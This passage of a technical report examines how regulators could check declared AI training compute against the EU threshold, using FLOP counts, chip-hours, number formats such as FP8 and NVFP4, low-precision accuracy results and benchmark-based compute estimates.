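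DeepSeek says it ran the linear layers in FP8 in both the forward and backward passes. The more sensitive parts stayed in BF16 or FP32, as in NVIDIA's NVFP4 run. A verifier guessing the format from utilisation alone would probably have picked BF16, because the 35% utilisation it implies is well inside the usual range of 20% to 60%, while the 17% implied by FP8 is below it. Low utilisation isn't a reliable sign of FP8 either. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a paper on Turkish legal language models, reports a median utilisation of 18.7% for one of its training runs, measured against the H100's BF16 peak.

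More detailed counts give higher totals for the same run. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training at about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion from the simple formula. Their figure implies a total of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and a rate of 386 TFLOP/s per chip, close to the 385 they report. They also report 432 TFLOP/s, which includes the whole attention matrix rather than only the half the model needs, and implies a total of 4.1 × 10^24. These two totals and the simple formula's are all defensible, and the highest is about 26% above the lowest.

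Zhao and colleagues also report V3's utilisation as 38.94% of the BF16 peak, even though most of the multiplications ran in FP8. A verifier who applied this percentage to the FP8 peak would get 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the correct figure. The peak rate in a developer's calculation is only a weak clue to the training format, because the developer may have used BF16 as a common reference.

The close agreement between DeepSeek's figures is also weaker evidence than it looks. The company says each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2,664,000. This suggests that DeepSeek calculated the total from the training speed instead of adding up logs. If so, the chip-hours aren't independent of the token count, and the 340 TFLOP/s above only shows that the claimed speed is possible.

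The Megatron Core measurement is better evidence for that speed, since it comes from a separate run on similar chips. Its 368 TFLOP/s is within 5% of DeepSeek's 385, so 2,048 H800s could plausibly have processed 14.8 trillion tokens in the 54 days implied by the chip-hours. Confirming that they did would require the operator's records.

### What 2026 models add

To repeat the full test, a verifier needs the token count, chip-hours and number format of the same run. Recent technical reports are useful for different parts of the test.

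The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion pre-training tokens for Beam, an open-weight model from the AI company Reflection. These figures give 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3. Reflection reports an average utilisation of 18% against a BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, or 405 TFLOP/s per chip. At that rate, pre-training would take about 2.3 million chip-hours, which a verifier could compare with the operator's records. As with DeepSeek, calculating utilisation against a BF16 peak doesn't establish that the run was in BF16.

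6ND can also miss much of Beam's training compute if it covers only pre-training. After pre-training, Reflection used 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards successful attempts. If all the chips ran throughout, they used 7.1 million chip-hours, about three times the pre-training estimate. Each would have needed to average only 132 TFLOP/s to match the compute of pre-training. GB300s reached 1,233 TFLOP/s on DeepSeek-V3 in the Megatron Core tests, although reinforcement learning is probably less efficient because much of the time goes into generating text. If a developer included this stage in one estimate but not the other, the two could easily differ by more than a factor of 2.

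According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA pre-trained its model of the same name on 25 trillion tokens using the NVFP4 format, and the "A12B" in the model's full name stands for 12 billion active parameters. These figures give a parameter-based estimate of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

A verifier who also knew the chip-hours could sometimes rule out BF16. Suppose such a run used chips with Beam's BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s. In BF16, it would need at least 222,000 chip-hours at 100% utilisation, or 370,000 at a more realistic maximum of 60%. If the operator's records showed only 150,000, BF16 would be impossible. A record of 600,000 would be compatible with BF16, FP8 or NVFP4, because any format can run slowly. A verifier can therefore use this arithmetic to catch a developer that declares BF16 for a fast low-precision run, but not one that declares NVFP4 for a run that was in BF16.

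This test becomes more useful as the gap between formats grows. On a Rubin chip, NVIDIA's mix of FP4 and BF16 has an average peak of 15.6 petaFLOP/s. A run that reached a quarter of that would deliver 3.9 petaFLOP/s, which is 97% of the chip's BF16 peak, so declaring it as a BF16 run would not be credible. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, would have looked like a normal BF16 run on its older chips.

Sometimes the chip model is enough to rule out accelerated training in a given number format. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a general-purpose model under the AI Act, pre-trained for about 235,000 A100-hours at 65.52 TFLOP/s per chip. Its developers multiplied the two to get a compute of about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.6% of the EU threshold. They give the rate as 21% of peak, which implies a peak of 312 TFLOP/s, the A100's rate for BF16 and FP16. Since the A100 has no FP8 or FP4 units, an operator's record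 that the chips were A100s would rule out an accelerated run in either format.

Arithmetic also easily finds a small discrepancy in the EngGPT2 figures. They put a later training stage at "roughly" 12,000 chip-hours over seven days on 64 chips, but 64 chips can provide only 10,752 chip-hours in exactly seven days. Rounding probably explains the difference. A regulator that treated every 12% mismatch as suspicious would spend most of its time on cases like this.

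### What an outsider can find out independently

A cross-check is stronger when some of its inputs come from someone other than the developer.

| Input | Possible outside source | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | purchase records, a cloud provider, site power | the chips may also do other work |
| Training time | cloud bills, site power over time, public dates | dates may not match the start and end of the run |
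| Peak rate | chip datasheets | depends on the format |
| Utilisation | comparison with similar runs | the developer knows the real value |
| Active parameters | the published weights and architecture | unavailable for closed models |
| Training tokens | none that is direct | the developer knows the real value |
| Number format | sometimes limited by the chip model | the developer knows which layers used which format |

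Chip purchases usually give only a loose upper limit on the number of chips used in a training run. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, as Erben and colleagues note, but it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384. A verifier who assumed that Meta used every chip for that model would overestimate the cluster by a factor of 21. Supplier figures are even harder to connect to a single run. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter. This figure helps to estimate the world's supply of computing power, but a verifier would still have to find out who received the chips and what they ran on them.

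Training dates can help check a declaration if the developer has disclosed its training speed. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 19.7 trillion tokens using 60 servers with B200 chips and reaching 7,200 tokens per second. That figure can't be the speed of the whole cluster, because training would then take 87 years. If it is the speed of one chip and each server has eight, training would take about 66 days. A verifier could compare the 66 days with cloud bills or the site's power use.

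When a developer publishes the architecture but not the weights, outsiders can calculate the number of parameters layer by layer. Epoch AI does this for the original 2017 Transformer and gets about 210 million, close to the reported 213 million.

Published comparisons generally have to rely on the developer's own token count. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists 6ND estimates for many open models, including 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Trinity Large, based on 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 2,048 B300 chips. If those chips averaged the same 405 TFLOP/s as Beam's, the run would take about 19 days. A much shorter run would cast doubt on the token count, but a longer one could just mean lower utilisation.

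### How Epoch AI estimates compute for closed models

Epoch AI makes estimates like these without a regulator's power to demand documents. It prefers to count operations from the architecture and data, because the hardware-based method usually requires an assumption about utilisation. Developers of closed models often don't publish the architecture or the token count, so Epoch AI estimates compute from the hardware instead. If too little is known about the hardware too, it can use benchmark scores, a method covered in a later section.

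For large runs with no reported utilisation, Epoch AI assumes a value based on similar models, typically 30% to 50%. One of its examples is OpenAI's ImageGPT, which took about 2,500 V100-days. The number format isn't public, so Epoch AI assumes FP16 because a major company trained the model in 2020. With a peak of 125 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the estimate is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

In its analysis of trends in training hardware, Epoch AI likewise uses the peak rate for the reported format, or for the most likely format if none is reported. Guessing the format was fairly safe when most large developers used 16-bit formats, but it's less safe now that some use FP8 or NVFP4 and others still use BF16. Even for older models, the guess can affect the result more than utilisation does. For MedBERT, a medical language model, Epoch AI says that not knowing the precision, or whether training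 used Tensor Cores, could change the result by a factor of 4.

Epoch AI gives each model one of three confidence labels, each standing for a 90% confidence interval. The last column applies these intervals to an estimate exactly at the EU threshold.

| Label | Uncertainty | Range around 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 either way | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | a factor of 10 either way | 10^24 to 10^26 |
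| Speculative | a factor of 31 either way | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI gives its estimate of GPT-4's training compute as an example of a speculative one, because it had to work out the hardware and training time from second-hand reports. Number format probably adds little to the uncertainty here, because GPT-4 trained on about 25,000 A100s, according to reports that Erben and colleagues cite, and A100s have no FP8 units.

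Even the "confident" range is much wider than the 30% margin that the Commission allows developers, and wider than the factor of 2 between BF16 and FP8 on an H100. Estimates from public information can therefore identify a model whose training compute is far above the threshold but was declared as far below it. They would be unlikely to expose a developer that declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that took 1.6 × 10^25.

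## Does a model's accuracy show which precision it was trained in?

Models trained in 8-bit (FP8) or 4-bit (NVFP4) formats score about as well on benchmarks as matching models trained in wider formats, a finding known as accuracy equivalence. A verifier therefore can't infer the training format from the finished model's accuracy, and the hardware-based estimate of training compute depends on that format.

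Training in a narrow format slightly raises a model's loss. The loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next, averaged over a large amount of text. To measure the increase, researchers train the same model twice on the same tokens, changing only the format, and report the difference in loss as a percentage. A verifier can't make this comparison because it has only one of the two models.

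### FP8 against BF16

Micikevicius and colleagues, who proposed E4M3 and E5M2 in 2022, trained language models of up to 175 billion parameters with inputs rounded to FP8. The results almost matched those of 16-bit training.

Before using FP8 for V3, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, in both FP8 and BF16, on roughly a trillion tokens each. The FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, a difference DeepSeek considered normal randomness between runs. In a 2026 study described below, repeated runs of other models differed by less than 0.07%, so FP8 may have caused some of DeepSeek's gap.

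### NVIDIA's test of NVFP4

By 2025, FP8 was established enough for NVIDIA to use it as the baseline in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*. The company trained a 12-billion-parameter model twice, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8, on 10 trillion tokens each time. Both runs kept some layers in BF16, though the FP8 run kept fewer.

The NVFP4 loss stayed less than 1% above the FP8 loss for the first 8 trillion tokens. NVIDIA then began to lower the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5%. A test that stopped before then would have missed the widening.

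The benchmark scores hardly changed:

| Subject | Benchmark | FP8 | NVFP4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | MMLU | 77.36 | 76.57 | −0.79 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 62.62 | 62.58 | −0.04 |
| | AGIEval English | 67.01 | 70.31 | +3.30 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 89.08 | 92.27 | +3.19 |
| | MATH | 83.32 | 81.48 | −1.84 |
| Multilingual | Global MMLU | 74.00 | 74.94 | +0.94 |
| | MGSM | 81.87 | 85.53 | +3.66 |
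| Code | HumanEval+ | 59.93 | 57.43 | −2.50 |
| | MBPP+ | 59.11 | 55.91 | −3.20 |
| Common sense | ARC Challenge | 91.81 | 91.81 | 0.00 |
| | HellaSwag | 83.83 | 83.09 | −0.74 |
| | OpenBookQA | 47.60 | 47.40 | −0.20 |
| | PIQA | 82.64 | 82.70 | +0.06 |
| | Winogrande | 80.58 | 78.77 | −1.81 |

NVFP4 scored higher on five benchmarks, lower on eight and the same on one, and the differences average almost zero. But the differences vary enough that the true average effect could be about a point in either direction. Both coding scores fell, which NVIDIA suspects is noise, partly because MBPP+ dropped at the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model).

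Switching to BF16 late in training, as NVIDIA suggests, can close the loss gap. When NVIDIA switched after 8.2 trillion tokens, for the last 18% of training, the loss matched the FP8 run's. Switching only the forward pass, which affected about 6% of the run's computation, reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%. A model can therefore finish with the loss expected of a wider format after spending four-fifths of its training in FP4.

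*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), a later NVIDIA white paper, says that earlier NVFP4 work simulated the format by rounding values to NVFP4 and then multiplying them in BF16. This appears to refer to the 12-billion-parameter test. The test's accuracy comparison is still informative, because the multiplied values had NVFP4's rounding errors. But simulating the format doesn't speed up training, so even clear signs of FP4 rounding in a model wouldn't prove that the chips had used their faster FP4 units.

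### Why the recipe has four parts

Simply converting everything to NVFP4 doesn't work, so NVIDIA's recipe has four additional parts. Removing or reducing any one of them made the loss worse when NVIDIA continued the 12-billion-parameter run from 3.43 trillion tokens.

Some layers stay in BF16 because training otherwise diverges, meaning the loss starts to rise instead of falling. The last layers are the most sensitive because rounding causes the largest errors in their weight gradients. Training was still stable when NVIDIA kept only the last four blocks of layers in BF16, fewer than in the main run.

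Random Hadamard transforms deal with outliers, very large values that leave the rest of their block to round to zero or to a few coarse steps. A Hadamard transform replaces the 16 values in a block with 16 different sums and differences of all of them, which spreads the outlier across the block. If A and B are the matrices to be multiplied and H is the transform, then

$$(AH)(H^{T}B) = AB$$

so the transform cancels out except for its effect on rounding. Flipping some signs at random makes it less likely that a regular pattern of outliers survives. NVIDIA uses the transform only in the multiplication that produces weight gradients. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, applying it to the other two multiplications made the loss worse.

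NVIDIA's two-dimensional scaling gives each 16 × 16 square of weights a single scale, so that each weight rounds to the same value in the forward and backward passes. The forward pass multiplies along the rows of a weight matrix and the backward pass along its columns, and the blocks have to run in the same direction as the multiplication. With ordinary blocks, a weight could round to 0.010 in one pass and 0.011 in the other. The backward pass would then compute gradients for a slightly different model from the one used in the forward pass.

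Stochastic rounding, the random rounding of gradients mentioned earlier, stops errors from building up in one direction. Ordinary rounding turns every scaled gradient of 0.2 into 0, while stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 40% of the time and into 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.2. But individual values become less accurate. When NVIDIA applied stochastic rounding to weights or activations in the 1.2-billion-parameter model, training diverged.

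Some effects appeared only at larger scale. Random sign flips made no difference to the 1.2-billion-parameter model, but the 12-billion-parameter model did worse without them.

### Newer recipes and larger models

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared recipes on an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters active. They trained both on up to a trillion tokens. Their best recipe, Mosaic, rounds gradients more accurately and uses better block scales. It also drops the two-dimensional scaling in NVIDIA's 2025 recipe, so this scaling isn't always necessary. Mosaic's final loss was less than 1.2% above the BF16 loss on the 8-billion model and less than 0.81% above it on the mixture-of-experts model. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's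 recipe.

Higher-precision layers were still necessary, because with all layers in NVFP4, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens, even with Mosaic. The ranking of the recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. Agrusa and colleagues say they haven't established whether their conclusions apply to larger production runs, other FP4 formats or training after pre-training.

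*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) compares FP4 recipes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 160 billion tokens. With NVIDIA's software and every block in NVFP4, the final loss was 1.34% higher than with BF16. Keeping the last four blocks in BF16 reduced the gap to 0.87%. Hu's own faster MXFP4 recipe had a gap of 2.11%. Hu ran each recipe once and never lowered the learning rate, so these gaps might have widened in a complete run.

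The best-documented production models pre-trained in FP4 are NVIDIA's. Nemotron 3 Super, covered above, was the first in its family to be trained this way. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, which NVIDIA trained on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4. NVIDIA didn't train a matching model in BF16, presumably because a second run would have been very expensive. It took checkpoints at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched them to BF16 and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. On average, the loss in NVFP4 was less than 0.4% higher than in these BF16 branches.

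A branch is a weaker comparison than a twin because it inherits all the earlier NVFP4 training, so it can't reveal damage that 74 billion tokens in BF16 don't repair. The gap for the branch from 16 trillion tokens fell to 0.03%, but both versions were diverging by then, so that figure isn't good evidence of equivalence.

| Model | Tokens | Comparison | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, NVIDIA's 2025 recipe | 1 trillion | BF16 twin | about 1.5% |
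| 8B, the same recipe with MXFP4 | 1 trillion | BF16 twin | about 2.5% |
| 12B, NVIDIA's 2025 recipe | 10 trillion | FP8 twin | slightly above 1.5% |
| Mixture of experts, 8B active | 1 trillion | BF16 twin | below 0.6% |
| 8B, Mosaic | 1 trillion | BF16 twin | below 1.2% |
| 30B, 3B active, Mosaic | 1 trillion | BF16 twin | below 0.81% |
| 8B Llama, Hu's recipes above | 160 billion | BF16 twin | 0.87% to 2.11% |
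| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 55B active | 20 trillion | BF16 branches | below 0.4% on average |

*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, the source of the 0.6% figure, concludes that the gap shrinks as models get larger. Most of the table fits this conclusion, but the rows also differ in recipe, architecture and length of training.

A model described as "pre-trained in FP4" may have used FP4 for only part of pre-training. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a model trained in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens, then in BF16 as the learning rate began to fall, under a schedule that ended at 6 trillion tokens. NVIDIA's newer Nemotron 3.5 Super started from the NVFP4-trained Nemotron 3 Super and learned from a larger model's outputs for another trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that an NVFP4 version retained 99.62% of the BF16 version's accuracy, but that figure measures the effect of converting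 a finished model to NVFP4, not of training in it.

### Evidence against equivalence

An earlier line of research was less optimistic about 4-bit training. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar and colleagues (2024) modelled low precision as a loss of parameters. If a model has N parameters stored in P bits, it performs like a smaller one with

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\left(1 - e^{-P/\gamma}\right)$$

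where γ is a constant fitted to experiments, and similar factors apply to other rounded values. They estimated that 7 or 8 bits make the best use of training compute, and that going below 4 would require disproportionately larger models. Their largest models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 26 billion tokens, without NVIDIA's full recipe. The later experiments don't refute the basic idea, since every 4-bit run in the table has a higher loss than its reference. They do suggest that a good recipe keeps the penalty small at 4 bits.

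Instability is a more practical concern. Nemotron 3 Ultra diverged twice, the first time after about 8 trillion tokens. NVIDIA had switched from FP32 to BF16 for adding up the output layer's gradients, and switching back fixed the problem, so the cause was the 16-bit accumulation and not the FP4 multiplications.

NVIDIA didn't find the cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching to BF16 at that point didn't stop it, which suggests that FP4 wasn't the cause. But the earlier FP4 training could still have made the model unstable, since there was no run in BF16 from the start to compare against. NVIDIA went back to 15 trillion tokens, began lowering the learning rate early and shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens.

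FP4 can also change training in ways that benchmarks don't show. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that, after a trillion tokens, a model trained in NVFP4 had about three times as many zero-valued weight gradients as an otherwise identical model trained in BF16. NVIDIA attributes this to NVFP4 rounding tiny gradients to zero. The number returned to normal after a switch to BF16.

Most of this evidence comes from NVIDIA, which sells the chips that make FP4 training fast. Hu's results are a partial check on the loss gaps, but not on the claim that benchmark scores stay the same over trillions of tokens.

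### How much compute is a 1% gap worth?

A 1% difference in loss sounds negligible, but it can take a lot of extra training to remove. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this scaling law for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

For 12 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.152 + 0.094 = 1.936. No amount of training can remove the 1.69. One per cent of the total is 0.019, which is a fifth of the 0.094 that depends on the number of tokens. With an exponent of 0.28, the same model's loss would be 1% higher if it trained on 5.1 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion. A 1% gap in loss therefore corresponds to an almost twofold difference in training compute.

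This is only a rough figure, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to runs of up to 500 billion tokens. Other laws give quite different answers:

| Basis | Exponent | Compute equivalent of a 1% gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020), a simple power law in compute | 0.050 | 1.2 times |
| NVIDIA's 8B test, extra tokens needed to close the gap | measured | 1.36 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) | 0.28 on tokens | 1.95 times |
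| Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), a new fit to the same data | 0.37 on tokens | 3.3 times |

The second row is the only direct measurement. In NVIDIA's test, MXFP4 ended about one percentage point behind NVFP4 and needed 36% more tokens to match it. For that smaller model and shorter run, the Hoffmann law would have predicted 54% more.

If 1% really corresponds to this much compute, it's a little surprising that the benchmarks don't show it. They may be too noisy, or rounding errors may affect answers to test questions less than a shortage of training data does, even when both raise the loss by the same amount.

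### Why a verifier can't use the gap

A verifier could identify the format fairly reliably from the loss if it had a twin model for comparison. Agrusa and colleagues trained each of their models three times with the same recipe, and the final losses of these repeat runs differed by less than 0.07%, compared with gaps of around 1% between formats. But a verifier has no twin, and it can't use another developer's model instead, because the loss also depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens.

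Benchmark scores are easier to compare across models, but many other choices affect them more than the format does. NVIDIA's own experiments show this for MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning:

| Change | Effect on MMLU-Pro (points) |
|---|---|
| NVFP4 instead of FP8 | −0.04 |
| Repeating the same run | varies by about 3 |
| Adding synthetic data modelled on benchmarks | +1.8 |
| Training the model to predict several tokens ahead | +2.8 |
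| A more efficient mixture-of-experts design | +4.6 |

Data can have much larger effects on individual benchmarks. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that the synthetic data raised the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. Adding legal texts to a smaller model's training data raised its average on a legal benchmark from 64.6 to 74.7. The variation between repeated runs also supports NVIDIA's view of its falling coding scores. The 30-billion-parameter model's coding scores varied by almost 4 points on average, more than either drop in the 12-billion-parameter test.

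A verifier who took a high score as evidence of a higher-precision training format could easily rank two models' formats in the wrong order. In NVIDIA's comparison, Nemotron 3 Ultra's base model, trained in 4-bit NVFP4, scored 79.1 on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which DeepSeek built on its V3 model trained in 8-bit FP8, scored 63.3.

A simple calculation shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose a verifier thinks BF16 and NVFP4 are equally likely, and expects NVFP4 to lower the score by a full point, which is about as much as the 12-billion-parameter test allows. Suppose also that it can predict a model's score from its size and token count with a standard deviation of 3 points, which is optimistic given the effects of data above. If the actual score is 3 points below the prediction for BF16, then

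$$\frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{NVFP4})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{BF16})} = \frac{e^{-\frac{1}{2}(2/3)^2}}{e^{-\frac{1}{2}(3/3)^2}} \approx 1.3$$

The probability of NVFP4 rises from 50% to 57%. If NVFP4 has no effect on scores, the probability stays at 50%. Accuracy alone is therefore almost no evidence of whether a developer used BF16, FP8 or a well-made NVFP4 recipe. At most, a very good model makes it unlikely that the developer trained every layer in FP4 without any of the usual precautions, because such runs tend to diverge.

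The loss could be more useful if the verifier had a mid-training checkpoint, along with the data and optimiser state. When NVIDIA switched Nemotron 3 Ultra's checkpoints to BF16, the NVFP4 loss averaged 0.25% to 0.28% higher than the BF16 loss over the first 5 billion tokens. A checkpoint from a BF16 run shouldn't show such a gap. NVIDIA did this to monitor its training, not to identify formats, so its reliability as a test is unknown. It also requires re-running part of the training, which a later section covers.

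### What equal accuracy means for verification

The benchmark results support the rule that every operation counts the same at any precision. If an NVFP4 operation contributed much less to a model's capabilities than an FP8 one, the 12-billion-parameter model should have scored noticeably lower. The loss gap might justify a discount, but the size of the discount would depend on the recipe, the scaling law and whether the developer finished in BF16. Counting all operations equally avoids arguments over these factors. The results don't cover 1-bit models, so they don't show how to count operations in those models.

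Equal accuracy also makes a declaration of low-precision training credible. In 2024, a verifier could reasonably have doubted that a strong model had been trained in a 4-bit format, because nobody had publicly documented such a run over trillions of tokens. Now a model's quality is no reason to either reject or accept a declaration of NVFP4 training.

A developer that declares BF16 but trains in NVFP4 can process more tokens on the same chips in the same time without getting a visibly worse model. Estimates of its training compute that assume 16-bit training would then be too low, so the format is worth checking.

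FP4 still speeds up complete training runs much less than the peak rates suggest. FP4 multiplication is four times as fast as BF16 on NVIDIA's GB200 chips and six times as fast on the GB300, but chips also spend time on other work. *Dory1.0-4B* reports an overall speedup of about 20%. *Quartet II* (2026), a paper on another NVFP4 recipe, reports speedups of 1.48 times for a 3.3-billion-parameter model and 1.68 times for an 11-billion-parameter model. Hu processed 18,800 tokens per second per chip in BF16, 27,100 with NVIDIA's software and four BF16 blocks, and up to 37,900 with custom code.

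A higher final loss can cancel much of that speed gain. Hu's run with four BF16 blocks was 1.44 times as fast as BF16, but its final loss was 0.87% higher. At NVIDIA's measured rate of 36% more tokens per percentage point of extra loss, closing this gap would take 1.31 times as many tokens, leaving a net speed gain of about 10%. The MXFP4 recipe was almost twice as fast as BF16, but its final loss was 2.11% higher, so its net gain would be only 3%. Under a scaling law that requires more tokens to close the gap, the MXFP4 recipe would be slower than BF16 overall.

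NVIDIA's switch to BF16 keeps more of the speed. If the NVFP4 part runs 1.5 times as fast as BF16 and the last 18% of training runs in BF16, the whole run takes

$$\frac{0.82}{1.5} + 0.18 \approx 0.73$$

of the time a BF16 run would need. The developer can then train on about 38% more tokens in the same time, with little or no loss penalty if NVIDIA's result carries over. Near the EU threshold, that would be enough to turn a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP into one of 1.1 × 10^25.

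The chip-hours test described earlier can use the same speed to reveal a false declaration of BF16. Hu's MXFP4 run reached 86.3% of the chip's BF16 peak, far above the usual range, while the BF16 run would have reached about 44%.

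## What else can a finished model reveal about its training?

Benchmark scores are better evidence of how much compute a run used than of its number format, because compute affects them more. Compute estimates based on these scores are typically wrong by about a factor of 2, and sometimes by a factor of 5. The weights give the exact number of parameters but not the number of training tokens. No published study appears to have recovered the number format, chips or software used to train a language model from its finished weights.

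### Reading compute off a scaling law

A verifier who knows a model's loss and number of parameters can solve a scaling law for the training tokens. With the law from Hoffmann and colleagues used above, this gives

$$D = \left(\frac{410.7}{L - 1.69 - 406.4/N^{0.34}}\right)^{1/0.28}$$

The scaling-law estimate for a 12-billion-parameter model with a loss of 1.936 is 10 trillion training tokens, or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. But a loss 1% higher would lower the estimate to 5.1 trillion tokens, and a loss 1% lower would raise it to 23 trillion. A scaling law fitted to one developer's models also may not apply to another's, because their losses aren't directly comparable.

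Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could use benchmark scores to infer training compute without asking for sensitive technical information, for example in spot checks of models declared clearly below the threshold.

Epoch AI already does this for closed models. It collects scores from models with known training compute and fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark. In its simplest form, ignoring the points a model gets by guessing, the curve and its inverse are

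$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\log_{10} C - m)}} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \log_{10} C = m + \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

where s is the score as a fraction, C is the training compute, and k and m are fitted constants. Each benchmark gives one estimate of the unknown model's compute, and Epoch AI takes the median.

Benchmark scores give the most precise estimates of training compute when they are near the middle of the curve. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* finds that scores on the GPQA Diamond science benchmark rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. If the curve has that slope at a score of 50%, one more point there means 1.2 times as much compute. Going from 95% to 96% would mean three times as much, so a benchmark that the best models have nearly solved is of little use for estimating their compute.

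With this method, Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.6 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Claude figure has some outside support. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI converts a similar statement about Claude 3.7 Sonnet into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

### How wrong are the estimates?

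Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew and estimating their compute from the remaining models. For the last three rows, it left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
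| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B (family left out) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B (family left out) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B (family left out) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Two models, Qwen-2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, were below the EU threshold by less than a factor of 2, and the method placed both above it. A regulator that relied on these estimates would have wrongly accused both developers. The method is more useful for the spot checks that Erben and colleagues have in mind. If a developer declares 10^24 FLOP and the model scores like one trained with 3 × 10^25, the 30-fold mismatch is well outside the errors in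 this test.

The known compute figures mostly come from developers' own statements about parameters and tokens, so the curves depend on those statements being accurate. Epoch AI also warns against using compute figures inferred from benchmarks to study how benchmarks relate to compute, because that would be circular. In a study of Chinese AI, Epoch AI estimated compute for 11 undisclosed models and called the results more speculative than most of its other figures.

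### What else raises a score?

Better algorithms let newer models reach the same score with less compute, so a curve fitted to older models overstates the compute of newer ones. Epoch AI therefore fits its curve only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and it didn't use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro because Google released it later than the others. If the compute needed for a given score fell by two-thirds every year, a two-year-old curve would overstate a new model's compute ninefold. A verifier could try to correct for this, but Erben and colleagues note that measuring algorithmic progress at the largest scales is prohibitively expensive and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

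*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on a single scale. This helps compare models that were tested on different benchmarks or that score near the maximum on older ones. But a better measure of capability doesn't show how much compute a developer needed to reach that capability.

Data can matter as much as algorithms. NVIDIA's synthetic data raised Nemotron 3 Ultra's GPQA score by 11 points, as described above. On Denain's slope, a gain of that size would look like more than eight times as much compute. Training on the benchmark questions or close copies can also make a model's compute look larger than it was. A verifier can reduce this problem by writing new questions, but it then needs new scores for all the comparison models too.

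Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, makes it harder to infer training compute from benchmark scores because the student can score like its teacher. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes a 56-billion-parameter NVIDIA model trained on 20 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and a 47-billion-parameter model distilled from it. The two models score within 2 points of each other on all 15 benchmarks reported for both. Since the Commission excludes the teacher's training from the student's total, a developer could honestly declare far less compute than the student's scores suggest.

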